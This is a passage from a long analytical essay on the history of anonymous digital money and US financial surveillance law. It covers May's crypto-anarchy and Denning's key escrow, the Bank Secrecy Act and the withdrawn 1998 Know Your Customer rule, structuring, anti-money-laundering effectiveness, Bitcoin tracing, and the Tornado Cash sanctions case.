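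The argument about enforcement was also weakest on payment. A government can impose an identity rule without breaking the encryption on a coin, by regulating the businesses that exchange coins for ordinary money. May called digital money "probably the weakest link" and expected governments to use banking and tax law against it. A cypherpunk version of ecash called Magic Money existed, but he admitted that many cypherpunks found it too difficult to use. He thought people could bring their gains into the ordinary economy through false invoices, art sales or foreign accounts, as money launderers already did, but each of these methods involves someone the police can question.

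The later history of e-gold, a digital currency founded in 1996 and backed by gold reserves, fits this objection. Nakamoto, a website with a course on the history of cryptocurrency, reports that e-gold handled more than $2 billion in transfers a year at its height and had few restrictions on who could join. Many criminals joined, and the US government prosecuted the company for money laundering and violating money transmitter laws. Customers lost access to their balances in 2008, and the government managed repayments over the next five years. E-gold is only a partial test of May's prediction because it didn't use his combination of blinded coins and remailers. But even with better cryptography, it would still have had reserves the government could seize and a founder it could prosecute. Bitcoin, which has no issuer, later posed a harder problem for regulators.

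The writer Kevin Kelly raised a similar doubt at the time. In a passage from his book *Out of Control*, archived by Elon University, he imagined an arms race in which a "digital IRS" answered every new disguise with a new method of surveillance. May replied that "encryption always wins". Yet in his own 1997 paper, May describes how an organisation can identify someone selling its secrets without breaking any encryption, by giving different people different false information. He also predicts "partial restrictions, workarounds, moves, and countermoves", which sounds more like Kelly's future than a choice between anarchy and total control.

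In 1993 May predicted a "nearly total collapse" in governments' ability to tax, but conceded that employees of an aircraft company or a supermarket would go on paying. In 1997 he expected no large effect on taxation for decades and accepted that severe penalties could keep digital cash out of ordinary use. He thought no law could deter those "at the margins", who had the most to gain from hiding. On that view, identity rules could cover most payments and still fail to stop the most determined criminals. That failure would matter much more to a government that introduced the rules to catch professional money launderers than to one that wants to tax wages.

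### Ordinary privacy and "abhorrent markets"

Finney wrote mainly about everyday purchases, such as groceries, software and electronic books. He wanted people to control information about themselves by holding the keys to it, rather than relying on a government to grant them that control. He mentioned a prediction that digital cash might first succeed on an illegal black market, but he didn't recommend that route. Still, he wanted anonymous systems in use before governments could react, and he worked on coins that anyone could issue. His examples were milder than May's, but nothing in the essay suggests that he would have accepted an identity rule.

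May welcomed tax avoidance and expected much worse. His manifesto accepted that many of the state's concerns were valid and that anonymous markets would make "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion" possible. He later explained that someone who wants to hire a killer risks approaching an undercover police officer, but with anonymous messages the two never meet, and an anonymous third party can hold the money until the murder is done. In November 1993, a member of the list asked whether a kidnapping scenario like the one von Solms and Naccache had described might turn the public against anonymous cash. May joked about it and said he didn't expect the government to allow such money but expected it to come anyway.

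Asked whether all this would be a good thing, May answered "mostly yes". He argued that states had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century and that digital contract killings could hardly come close. But he counted everyone killed by the worst governments and did not estimate how many of those deaths untraceable money would have prevented, which is the relevant number. He admitted that nobody could speak accurately about the matter, and said he preferred to look on the bright side because he saw little choice about crypto anarchy. In the list's FAQ, which he compiled in 1994, he took the more modest position that privacy should be defended even if it means that police cannot catch some criminals.

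Hughes's manifesto doesn't discuss crime. Hughes agreed with May that nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system, and he wrote that the cypherpunks didn't much care whether their critics approved. But he wrote that privacy must be part of a "social contract" and extends only as far as other people cooperate. May, by contrast, expected anonymous markets to spread even if most people disliked them.

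### Denning, key escrow and the vote May expected to lose

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who supported police access to encrypted data, wrote the fullest contemporary reply to May. In *The future of cryptography*, Denning (1996) agreed that everyone should have encryption but thought crypto anarchy would bring disorder and that most people wouldn't choose it. She followed the philosopher Adam Ferguson, who held that freedom lay in applying just restraints to everyone, including magistrates.

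Denning had interviewed investigators in May 1995 and found that they had come across encryption in numerous cases, including child pornography, drugs, espionage and murder. She also cited FBI director Louis Freeh's example of an alleged plot in the Philippines to assassinate Pope John Paul II and bomb an American airliner. Her remedy was key escrow, in which a trusted body holds a spare key and releases it to investigators who have a court order. The US government's Clipper chip, announced in 1993, divided each spare key between two agencies. Denning suggested similar arrangements for digital cash and remailers, so that a court could have a payment traced.

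Denning argued that companies and individuals would adopt key escrow voluntarily because it would let them recover lost keys and because the government would allow exports of strong encryption that included it. Peter Monta complained on the cypherpunks' list that this amounted to solving the problem by having everyone agree that escrow was good. May (1996), in *Re: Doctor Denning*, replied that her essay contained essentially nothing to rebut. Both were too dismissive, since Denning had given practical reasons why businesses might want escrow. But those reasons wouldn't persuade a kidnapper, who could keep using software without it. May did admit that better criticisms existed. The economist David Friedman had suggested to him over dinner how a state might head off crypto anarchy, but May, who was glad that Friedman was on his side, didn't pass the suggestions on.

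May gave a longer answer in his 1997 paper. People also use locked doors, curtains and whispers to hide crimes, he argued, and free societies don't ban them or allow random searches. He mocked officials for invoking "the Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse": nuclear terrorists, child pornographers, money launderers and drug dealers. He also argued that encrypted money is indistinguishable from encrypted speech, so a ban on one would require officials to inspect the other. This is a serious objection to policing private messages, but it doesn't apply to a rule that a bank must check a passport when someone opens an account. In *Flood Control on the Information Ocean*, the law professor Michael Froomkin (1996) took a position between May's and Denning's. He thought new technology left societies some broad choices, but in other areas the law would have to adapt to facts not everyone would welcome.

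Denning's forecast about encryption fared poorly. Nakamoto recounts that the United States eventually relaxed its export controls, which removed one of the main incentives she had counted on. In a message quoted in *Re: Denning backs away from GAK* (1997), a thread about "government access to keys", May says Denning had begun to reconsider because her own research didn't show that the lack of escrow had much effect on many criminal cases. In her 1995 interviews, she had counted cases in which investigators encountered encryption, not cases they lost because of it. Neither finding is much evidence about untraceable money, which hardly anyone was using.

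Denning's point about what most people would choose was harder to answer, and May didn't really contest it. He told the journalist Steven Levy that his side would lose if Americans voted on cryptography. Levy reports that May considered fears about crime "ultimately irrelevant", because he thought the technology would spread anyway. So if governments could in fact enforce their rules, May had no democratic case against them. Finney and Hughes had arguments for privacy that voters might accept even then.

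### How digital cash reached the Extropians

The readers of *Extropy* and the members of an associated mailing list called themselves Extropians. They were transhumanists and mostly hostile to government. Finney had come across Chaum's work while reading about cryptography in a library. In *Why remailers…* (1992), a message from that November, he recalled that it "just blew me away" and seemed to provide the technology for the world of Vernor Vinge's science fiction. According to *Cypherpunk Realism*, a later history, he joined the cypherpunks at the invitation of "fellow Extropian Tim May" and then promoted Chaum's ecash to other Extropians. As part of that effort, he addressed them by name in his *Extropy* essay and told them how to contact the cypherpunks' list.

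On 16 November 1993 Greg Downing asked on the Extropians list what Extropians should do about government. May answered that cryptography and digital money might cause the state to decline or even collapse, attached his 1988 manifesto and recommended the cypherpunks' list. Extropians had already discussed the dangers. In 1994 May wrote that Friedman and the economist Robin Hanson had considered at length how to deal with extortionists and would-be assassins, and that much of this discussion took place on the Extropians list in 1992 and 1993.

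Early worries about advanced AI also circulated among the Extropians, but Finney's essay and May's posts don't mention them. May came closest when he compared the coming change with the "singularity", a term Vinge and others used for a sudden, drastic technological transformation. He preferred to call it a "phase change", like ice melting, because he didn't believe anything could accelerate without limit. He associated the singularity with nanotechnology, and his hopes and fears in those posts were about taxes, black markets and the power of the state.

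## The US bank identity rule withdrawn in 1999 and its successor

In the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Congress ordered US banks to keep records on their customers for the government. Despite its name, the act reduces the secrecy of bank accounts. Banks had been keeping these records for about sixteen years when May predicted in 1988 that governments would soon be unable to stop anonymous dealing.

The U.S. Supreme Court described Congress's reasons for passing the Bank Secrecy Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Some larger banks had stopped photocopying cheques, which deprived investigators of evidence. Americans were also using secret accounts abroad, especially in Switzerland, to evade taxes and hide the proceeds of fraud. The Act left the details to the Treasury, whose early regulations required banks to record the identity and taxpayer number of anyone who opened an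 account and keep film copies of most cheques over $100. Investigators needed a subpoena or similar legal order to see these records, but banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the tax authorities automatically.

The California Bankers Association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the Act. They argued mainly that a bank copying cheques on government orders was seizing its customers' records for the government, in breach of the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Court held, by six votes to three, that merely storing the records was neither a search nor a seizure, and that banks had their own stake in transactions to which they were parties. It declined to decide whether the $10,000 reports violated depositors' rights, because none of them claimed to have made a transaction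 that large.

Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, voted with the six-justice majority but wrote that payments can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that at some point government access to this information would intrude on legitimate expectations of privacy.

### Miller and the third-party doctrine

Two years later, Powell wrote the opinion that left bank customers with very little constitutional protection. In January 1973, firefighters had found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey at a burning warehouse that Mitch Miller rented in Georgia. Federal agents served subpoenas on his two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques and statements without telling him. Investigators got "one or two" leads from the records, and prosecutors used the cheques at his trial to show that he had rented a truck and bought metal pipe.

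Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the court should have excluded the records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they were the banks' business records. The Court reasoned that Miller had voluntarily given the banks the information and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. The Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that the banks keep copies did not change the Court's conclusion.

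*Miller* is one of the main cases behind the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company or another person, even if they expected it to be used for only one purpose. Congress can still protect such information by statute. It partly did so in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which usually requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records but has many exceptions.

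In his dissent, Justice Brennan quoted at length from a 1974 decision by California's highest court, which had reached the opposite result under nearly identical wording in the state constitution. The California judges reasoned that people don't really disclose information to a bank voluntarily, since nobody can take part in modern economic life without an account. They described a person's bank records as "a virtual current biography", much like the dossiers Chaum feared a decade later. Justice Marshall complained that the Court had told depositors in 1974 it was too early to object, because the government hadn't yet asked for their records, and was now telling Miller it was too late, because the records belonged to the bank.

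I find no good answer to Marshall in the majority opinion, but the majority was right that a bank has to read a cheque to pay it. With ecash, the law would have been the same and a bank could still have received a subpoena, but because it signed each coin blind, it would have had no link between payer and shop to hand over.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided in June, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained location records from Google for phones near the scene. The Court held that this was a search, even though the users had let Google collect the data. It relied on an earlier decision that had distinguished phone location records from bank records because location records reveal far more and people don't really share them in the ordinary sense. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie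 Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) interpret the decision as a two-part test, under which the doctrine no longer applies if the data are highly sensitive and the customer did not share them for the company to see or use. A full payment history might well count as highly sensitive. But someone who writes a cheque does want the bank to read it, so *Miller* probably still governs bank records.

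### What banks would have had to learn

By the late 1990s banks also had to report transactions they found suspicious, though no law specifically required them to search for any. Four federal regulators tried to add such a requirement on 7 December 1998 by publishing nearly identical "Know Your Customer" proposals. The version from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, covered about 6,000 state-chartered banks that were not members of the Federal Reserve System. The FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1998) set out what each bank's programme would have to do.

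Suppose a teacher opens an account. The bank would establish who she is, perhaps from a document with her photograph and signature. It would then determine the source of her funds, which the FDIC thought would be simple for someone who lives on a salary. It would use her early transactions and those of similar customers to work out what was normal for her, say one salary deposit of $3,000 a month and a few dozen small payments. If she later sold her car and deposited $9,000 in cash, the bank's computers might flag the deposit as a departure from that pattern, although it was too small for an automatic cash report. An employee would have to decide whether it was suspicious enough to report. The FDIC told banks not to report every unusual transaction and to concentrate on patterns and on single transactions with signs of risk.

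Wealthy clients would face more questions. Banks might have to review each significant transaction in a private banking account and identify the true owners of money held through a trust or an investment company. If a prospective customer refused to answer, the FDIC considered it sound practice not to open the account. Existing customers would face few questions, because the bank could work out their normal behaviour from data it already held. FDIC examiners could require a bank to produce the supporting documents within 48 hours.

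The FDIC acknowledged that banks would gather information that could invade customers' privacy if misused. It expected them to collect only what the regulation required and to use it for nothing else. But this expectation appeared only in the introduction, and the regulation itself set no limit on use and no penalty for misuse. Finney had doubted that anyone could enforce rules about how organisations use data.

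The FDIC considered making the programmes voluntary but concluded that customers would refuse to answer or move to a bank that didn't ask. It also rejected an exemption for roughly 3,950 small banks because criminals would move their business to them. Hughes had called this behaviour regulatory arbitrage. The FDIC estimated that the paperwork would take each bank 20 hours on average, mostly in the first year, assuming banks already had most of the information on file.

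### A quarter of a million comments

Opponents were organising before the proposal was officially published. In November, Hettinga (1998), a promoter of digital cash, passed on an alert that quoted the FDIC's plan and gave a deadline of 27 December for comments, though the published deadline was 8 March. On 6 December, the day before publication, someone forwarded a similar warning to the cypherpunks' list under the title *Feds And FDIC To Monitor All Your Personal Financial Activities* (1998). These posts show that people on the list knew about the proposal, but not that the cypherpunks caused the protest that followed.

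In March 1999 the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the FDIC had received a record 225,000 letters and emails about the plan, and that its chairman, Donna Tanoue, would urge her colleagues to drop it. The FDIC's withdrawal notice, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999), put the final count at 254,394, of which only 105 supported the rule. The Federal Reserve (1999) received more than 17,000 comments on its version. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, counted over 16,000 in *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999), nearly all of them hostile. The FDIC received about fifteen times as many comments as either of the other agencies on an almost identical rule, possibly because the alerts on the mailing lists quoted the FDIC's text.

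Most of the writers were private citizens who considered the rule an invasion of privacy. They also argued that banks would pass on the cost and that the rule wouldn't stop money laundering. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *"Know Your Customer" as Incoherent Privacy Policy* accused the government of inconsistency for trying to restrict how private companies used personal information while expanding its own collection.

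Banks opposed the rule just as strongly, for partly different reasons. They worried about the cost, about losing customers to financial firms the rule didn't cover, and about diverting staff from preparations for the year 2000 computer problem. They also said they already knew their customers well enough.

On 23 March 1999, fifteen days after the comment period closed, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS, which regulated savings associations) announced that they were withdrawing the proposal. Their joint statement, *Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rule* (1999), called the number of comments unprecedented.

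May had expected to lose any public vote on cryptography. The 1999 comments are the closest thing to a vote in this history, and they were heavily against the government's proposal. They are a poor guide to public opinion, since people who are content with a proposal rarely write to a regulator. The commenters wanted banks not to profile ordinary customers, but they weren't asking for untraceable money, so their position was closer to Hughes's than to May's.

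After the withdrawal, banks still had to report suspicious activity and large cash transactions. The OCC still believed that they should identify their customers and look for illegal conduct, and it noted that the large majority of national banks already had procedures for both.

### Section 326 and the customer identification program

Congress returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. The Treasury and the bank regulators issued joint final rules in May 2003, and banks had to comply by October that year.

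Each bank must now have a written customer identification program (CIP). Before opening an account, it must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, which for Americans is usually the social security number. Individuals must also give their date of birth. The bank must then verify enough of this information, within a reasonable time, to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. It can inspect a passport or driving licence, or compare the details with a credit agency's records. It must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, tell customers why it is asking for it, and decide in advance what to do if it can't verify someone. The Commerce Department borrowed this procedure in 2024 for its proposed rule on cloud providers.

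Under a CIP, a bank establishes who a customer is when the account opens. The 1998 proposal would also have required the bank to learn how that customer normally behaves. Regulators later added much of the rest of the proposal through other rules, most importantly a customer due diligence rule that the Treasury issued in 2016 and which took effect in 2018.

| Duty | 1998 proposal | 2003 CIP rule | Other rules since 2001 |
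|---|---|---|---|
| Identify new customers | Yes | Yes | |
| Identify existing customers | If the bank has reason for doubt | Not if the bank reasonably believes it knows them | |
| Find the owners behind a company | Yes, in many cases | Usually not | Yes, from 2018 |
| Learn the source of funds | Yes | No | For private banking accounts held by foreigners |
| Learn what activity to expect | Yes | No | Yes, as part of a "risk profile", from 2018 |
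| Monitor for unusual activity | Yes | No | Yes, explicitly from 2018 |
| Check lists of suspected terrorists | No | Yes, if the government designates a list for the purpose | |

The public defeated the rule in 1999, but most of its contents were in force nineteen years later. A major terrorist attack had changed the politics. The later rules were also introduced in stages, starting with identification, the least intrusive part because most people already expected to show it at a bank. I suspect both the attack and the staging mattered, though the attack alone would probably have been enough to bring back identification.

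### Staying under $10,000

Banks had to report cash transactions only above a set amount, and people soon tried to stay below it. Someone with $27,000 in cash can make three deposits of $9,000 on different days without triggering a report. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is called structuring. Banks must add up a customer's cash transactions within a day, so splitting a deposit within one day doesn't work, but a customer can still spread deposits over several weeks or use several banks and helpers.

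Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. It is illegal even if the money was earned legally, because the offence is avoiding the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and wanted to pay $100,000 of it in cash. The casino told him it would have to report the payment, and provided a car and driver to take him to several banks to buy cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

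Enforcement then caught people with no other crime to hide. A restaurant that takes in $8,000 or $9,000 in cash each weekend can produce the same pattern of deposits as a drug dealer. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of the tax authorities' seizures for structuring and found that in most of them the money had come from legal sources. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or had been structured to conceal another crime.

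Inflation has lowered the fixed reporting threshold in real terms. In the early 1970s, $10,000 was worth roughly $80,000 in 2026 money, so the reports now cover far smaller transactions than they did at first. The government has also deliberately lowered the threshold for some businesses. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) renewed an order in September 2026 requiring money transfer and currency exchange businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000. Structuring is more laborious under this order, because moving $27,000 without a report takes at least 28 transactions rather than three. The government also receives reports on many people who are cashing a pay cheque.

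### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

Authorities seize very little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seized and froze probably about 0.2 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2016 that member states confiscated about 1 percent of criminal proceeds.

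Ronald Pol reached an even lower figure in a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, concluding that anti-money-laundering policy affected less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. He compared published estimates of criminal proceeds with the amounts that authorities recovered. On his rough global figures, criminals made about $3 trillion a year and governments recovered about $3 billion. He also found that the estimated compliance costs of banks and other firms were more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

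The $3 trillion figure is the least reliable part of this calculation, because researchers extrapolate it from patchy data on drugs, fraud and other crimes. But only a huge error would make the policy look effective on this measure. If criminals made a tenth as much, the authorities would still be recovering just 1 percent. Pol's cost comparison is easier to challenge, because it treats recovered money as the only benefit and relies on uncertain estimates of compliance spending.

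The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has produced more careful figures for individual banks. It studied eleven banks and reported in 2020 that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act had cost them between 0.4 and 2.4 percent of their operating expenses in 2018. The smaller banks generally spent a larger share, as banks had predicted in 1999.

The number of reports is harder to defend. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial firms sent FinCEN about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that police or prosecutors followed up on a median of 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports. That probably understates how often investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without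 contacting the bank. Still, banks have a strong incentive to report too much, because they can be penalized for missing a suspicious transaction but risk almost nothing by reporting an innocent one.

Some customers lose their accounts. The GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. It couldn't say how many of the customers affected had done anything wrong. A bank may find it cheaper to drop a business that handles a lot of cash than to investigate it. Until recently, the customer might also have received no explanation, because the law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a report and many banks preferred to say nothing.

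### Deterrence and investigation

Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure. Congress justified the Bank Secrecy Act by its "high degree of usefulness" in investigations, and an investigation can succeed without recovering any money. Miller's bank records, for example, weren't used to intercept the proceeds of his whiskey, but they helped prove that he had rented the truck and bought the materials. The GAO's 2020 report also found that more than 72 percent of personnel surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. FinCEN has used the reports to study broader types of crime. Morrison Foerster notes that in September 2026 FinCEN identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to online investment scams from 33,904 reports.

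The claim about investigations seems right to me, although the GAO's survey could not show how many cases would have failed without a report. The claim about deterrence is much harder to test. Identity checks plainly make laundering more awkward, since criminals hire front men, set up companies and pay professionals to get around them. Some would-be offenders presumably give up, but nobody can count the crimes this prevents, so neither Pol's figures nor the defenders' examples settle how much the checks deter.

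The seizure figures are consistent with May's view that the most determined criminals would get through, but equally consistent with a system that stops amateurs and leaves professionals to the police. A government could reasonably want such a system, provided it didn't claim the system would cut off organised crime.

### American reforms up to 2026

By 2026 US regulators had accepted part of the criticism. Congress had ordered an overhaul in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, and in April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for the compliance programmes of banks, casinos, brokers and others. The five main reforms listed in Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* include letting firms devote more attention to high risks and less to low ones, and requiring examiners to stop substituting their own judgement for a firm's reasonable decisions. FinCEN also conceded that no firm can detect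 and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The other bank regulators proposed matching rules, and the Federal Reserve joined them in July.

Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) points out that the proposal does not cover changes to suspicious activity and cash reports, or more openness from police and FinCEN about how they use them. I think the second omission matters more, because without that information nobody outside government can check whether 4.6 million reports a year are worth having.

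FinCEN also delayed or dropped other plans to collect information. It postponed its programme and reporting rules for investment advisers until 2028 (Bolter, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs*), and a separate proposal to give advisers their own CIP rule remained unfinished. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and to extend the requirement to cryptocurrency. In September 2026 the agencies told banks that they may discuss a suspicious transaction with the customer and explain why they have restricted or closed an account, as long as they don't reveal whether they have filed a report.

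The reforms fit together least well on company ownership. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the government, a duty Congress had created to stop criminals hiding behind shell companies. Yet Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reported in September that FinCEN was preparing a new rule on how banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners. A bank that wants to know who controls a US company will therefore have to ask the company, and will have no complete federal register to check the answer against.

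## Bitcoin, identified exchanges and the dispute over mixers

The Bank Secrecy Act works through businesses that handle other people's money. In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed digital money that didn't need such businesses. *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008), an email announcing the design, described electronic cash with no "mint or other trusted parties". The design borrowed from Hashcash, which the cypherpunk Adam Back had devised against junk email, and Hal Finney, another cypherpunk, received the first bitcoin payment in January 2009.

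### A public ledger in place of a bank

DigiCash's banks prevented double spending by keeping a list of spent coins. Bitcoin gives that job to a network of computers whose owners needn't know or trust one another. To make a payment, the owner of some bitcoin signs and broadcasts a message assigning it to the recipient's address, a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key. Computers called miners gather these messages into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle for each one. Solving it takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check the answer at once. The winner adds the block to the chain of earlier blocks and receives new coins. Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can change an old payment without redoing the work, as Nakamoto explains in *Bitcoin*, the paper setting out the design. If someone signs the same coin over to two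 people, the network accepts only one of the payments.

The computers can check that a coin is unspent only if they can see earlier payments, so Bitcoin publishes all of them. Unlike ecash, which hid the link between withdrawal and deposit from a bank that knew its customers' names, Bitcoin shows every link but attaches no names. In the privacy section of the paper, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Bitcoin White Paper*, Nakamoto compares this to a stock exchange's "tape", which lists the time and size of trades without naming the traders. He recommends using a new address for each transaction so that outsiders can't link them to one person.

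### One payment and one name

Suppose Ana, a translator, also writes for a political magazine under a pen name. The magazine pays her in bitcoin from address M, which it publishes to attract donations. She later buys more bitcoin from an exchange that has a copy of her passport. A payment has to use up everything received in an earlier transaction, so her software sends any change to a new address. Leaving out fees, the record might look like this:

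| Payment | What everyone can see | What an investigator can infer once the exchange names Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The magazine pays her | M sends 0.005 bitcoin to D | Nothing yet |
| She withdraws bitcoin from the exchange | The exchange sends 0.010 to A | Ana owns A |
| She buys a camera | A sends 0.003 to B and 0.007 to C | Either B or C is probably her change |
| She buys a laptop | C and D together send 0.011 to E and 0.001 to F | C and D have the same owner, so C was her change and she is the magazine's writer |

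Ana used a new address every time, as Nakamoto recommended, but no single address held enough to pay for the laptop. She combined C and D, which revealed that they belonged to the same person. In a passage included in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *The Quotable Satoshi*, Nakamoto warned that such payments are sometimes unavoidable, and that anyone who learns who owns one key may be able to find the owner's other transactions. The exchange knows nothing about the magazine, but an investigator could make the connection years later because the record is permanent.

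These inferences can be wrong. For example, several people can combine their coins in a single transaction, and some do so to mislead observers. But the method worked well enough in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013) for Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues to group addresses that appeared to have the same owner. Once they knew that one address belonged to a business, they could attribute the whole group to that business. They followed coins from several thefts and from Silk Road, an online drug market, and argued that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to find out who was paying whom. Their co-author Kirill Levchenko said in a UC San Diego news release that most users were gambling or speculating, and that the speculators moved their coins to exchanges where they could sell them for dollars. Many coins could therefore be traced to an exchange that could identify its customers.

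### Identity checks at the exchange

In March 2013, FinCEN explained how AML rules applied to virtual currencies (FinCEN 2013). It distinguished users, who obtain a currency to buy goods or services, from exchangers, who trade it as a business, and administrators, who issue it and can redeem it. Exchangers and administrators generally count as money transmitters, so they must register with FinCEN, keep records and file reports. Users have none of these duties. A company that issued and redeemed its own ecash would fit the definition of an administrator. Bitcoin has no administrator, so the duties fell only on its exchangers.

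FinCEN at first treated anyone who created bitcoin and sold it for dollars as a money transmitter. In later rulings, summarised by JD Supra, it decided that miners and investors could trade for themselves without taking on a money transmitter's duties. It also ruled that producing and distributing software was not, by itself, money transmission.

The exchange therefore had to know who Ana was, but she could pay the laptop seller without either of them registering with anyone. As May had expected, the government was applying banking law to digital money. A small trader can also count as an exchanger. Salvatore (2026) reports in *1st Circ. Backs Mass. Crypto Trader's Conviction* that a federal appeals court upheld a Massachusetts bitcoin dealer's convictions for money laundering and unlicensed money transmission in December 2026.

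### How Tornado Cash breaks the trail

Ana could have protected her pen name with a mixer, which pools many people's coins so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose currency is ether. Ethereum can store programs called smart contracts, which run automatically when someone sends them money or instructions.

The fullest plain description of the mixer is in Willett (2024), a court opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. A user sends 100 ether to a contract that accepts only deposits of that size, and she keeps a secret password. Later she uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Cryptography lets her prove that she holds the password to one deposit without revealing which one, and the contract records a one-time code so that she can't withdraw twice. Equal deposits serve the same purpose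 as Chaum's standard denominations. As with ecash, her anonymity depends on how many other people use the pool.

Ethereum charges a fee for each transaction, including the withdrawal. If the user covers this fee by sending ether from her old address to the new one, she recreates the link she wanted to break. She can instead use a relayer, a third party who pays the fee and deducts it from the withdrawal along with a charge. On a withdrawal of 100 ether, with a fee of 1 ether and a charge of 2, she receives 97.

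Tornado Cash's developers, who included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, uploaded the first contracts in 2019. They could initially change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter the pools, shut them down or refuse a user. Some optional parts, such as the register of relayers, could still be changed.

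### The 2022 sanctions and the Van Loon decision

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) placed Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. The order named the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. In November OFAC replaced it with an order that included 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could still read and discuss the code, but they needed a licence even to retrieve money they had already deposited.

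The government was concerned about North Korea. According to Willett's opinion, the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation linked to the North Korean state, had stolen almost a billion dollars in cryptocurrency and laundered some of it through Tornado Cash. More than 65 percent of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency passed through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019, and the proceeds helped pay for weapons programmes. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. Many users may have had other reasons for using mixers, though the rest of the money wasn't necessarily lawful.

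Six users sued, and several had good reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment to him. Kevin Vitale started using the mixer after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Chaum had warned of similar dangers, but on a public blockchain anyone can see the payment records.

The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign person and that its unchangeable contracts were not property. The trial court ruled for the Treasury, but on 26 November 2024 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reversed the decision. The 1977 sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Judge Willett wrote that property must be something a person can own. Owners can normally exclude others from what they own, but nobody could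 exclude anyone from the pools.

The Treasury replied that its own definition of property included contracts and services. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with money. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, whereas a program that nobody controls has no one to make a contract. He also rejected the argument about services because he thought a service required human effort and considered the code a tool.

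The court didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction, and it didn't consider free speech because the users had not appealed their defeat on that claim. It also left Congress free to change the law. Under the court's reasoning, developers who keep an off switch are easier to sanction than those who destroy it, which gives developers a reason to destroy it. But Willett was right that the sanctions didn't stop North Korean hackers from withdrawing money, because the contracts kept running. The sanctions mainly restrained people who obey American law. They may still have made laundering harder, since criminals have fewer people to hide among when lawful users leave a mixer.

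The Treasury didn't appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 because of "novel legal and policy issues". WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reports that the Treasury said it had exercised its discretion, which conceded nothing about the law. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court, government lawyers argued that the delisting had made the case moot.

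### The prosecution of Roman Storm

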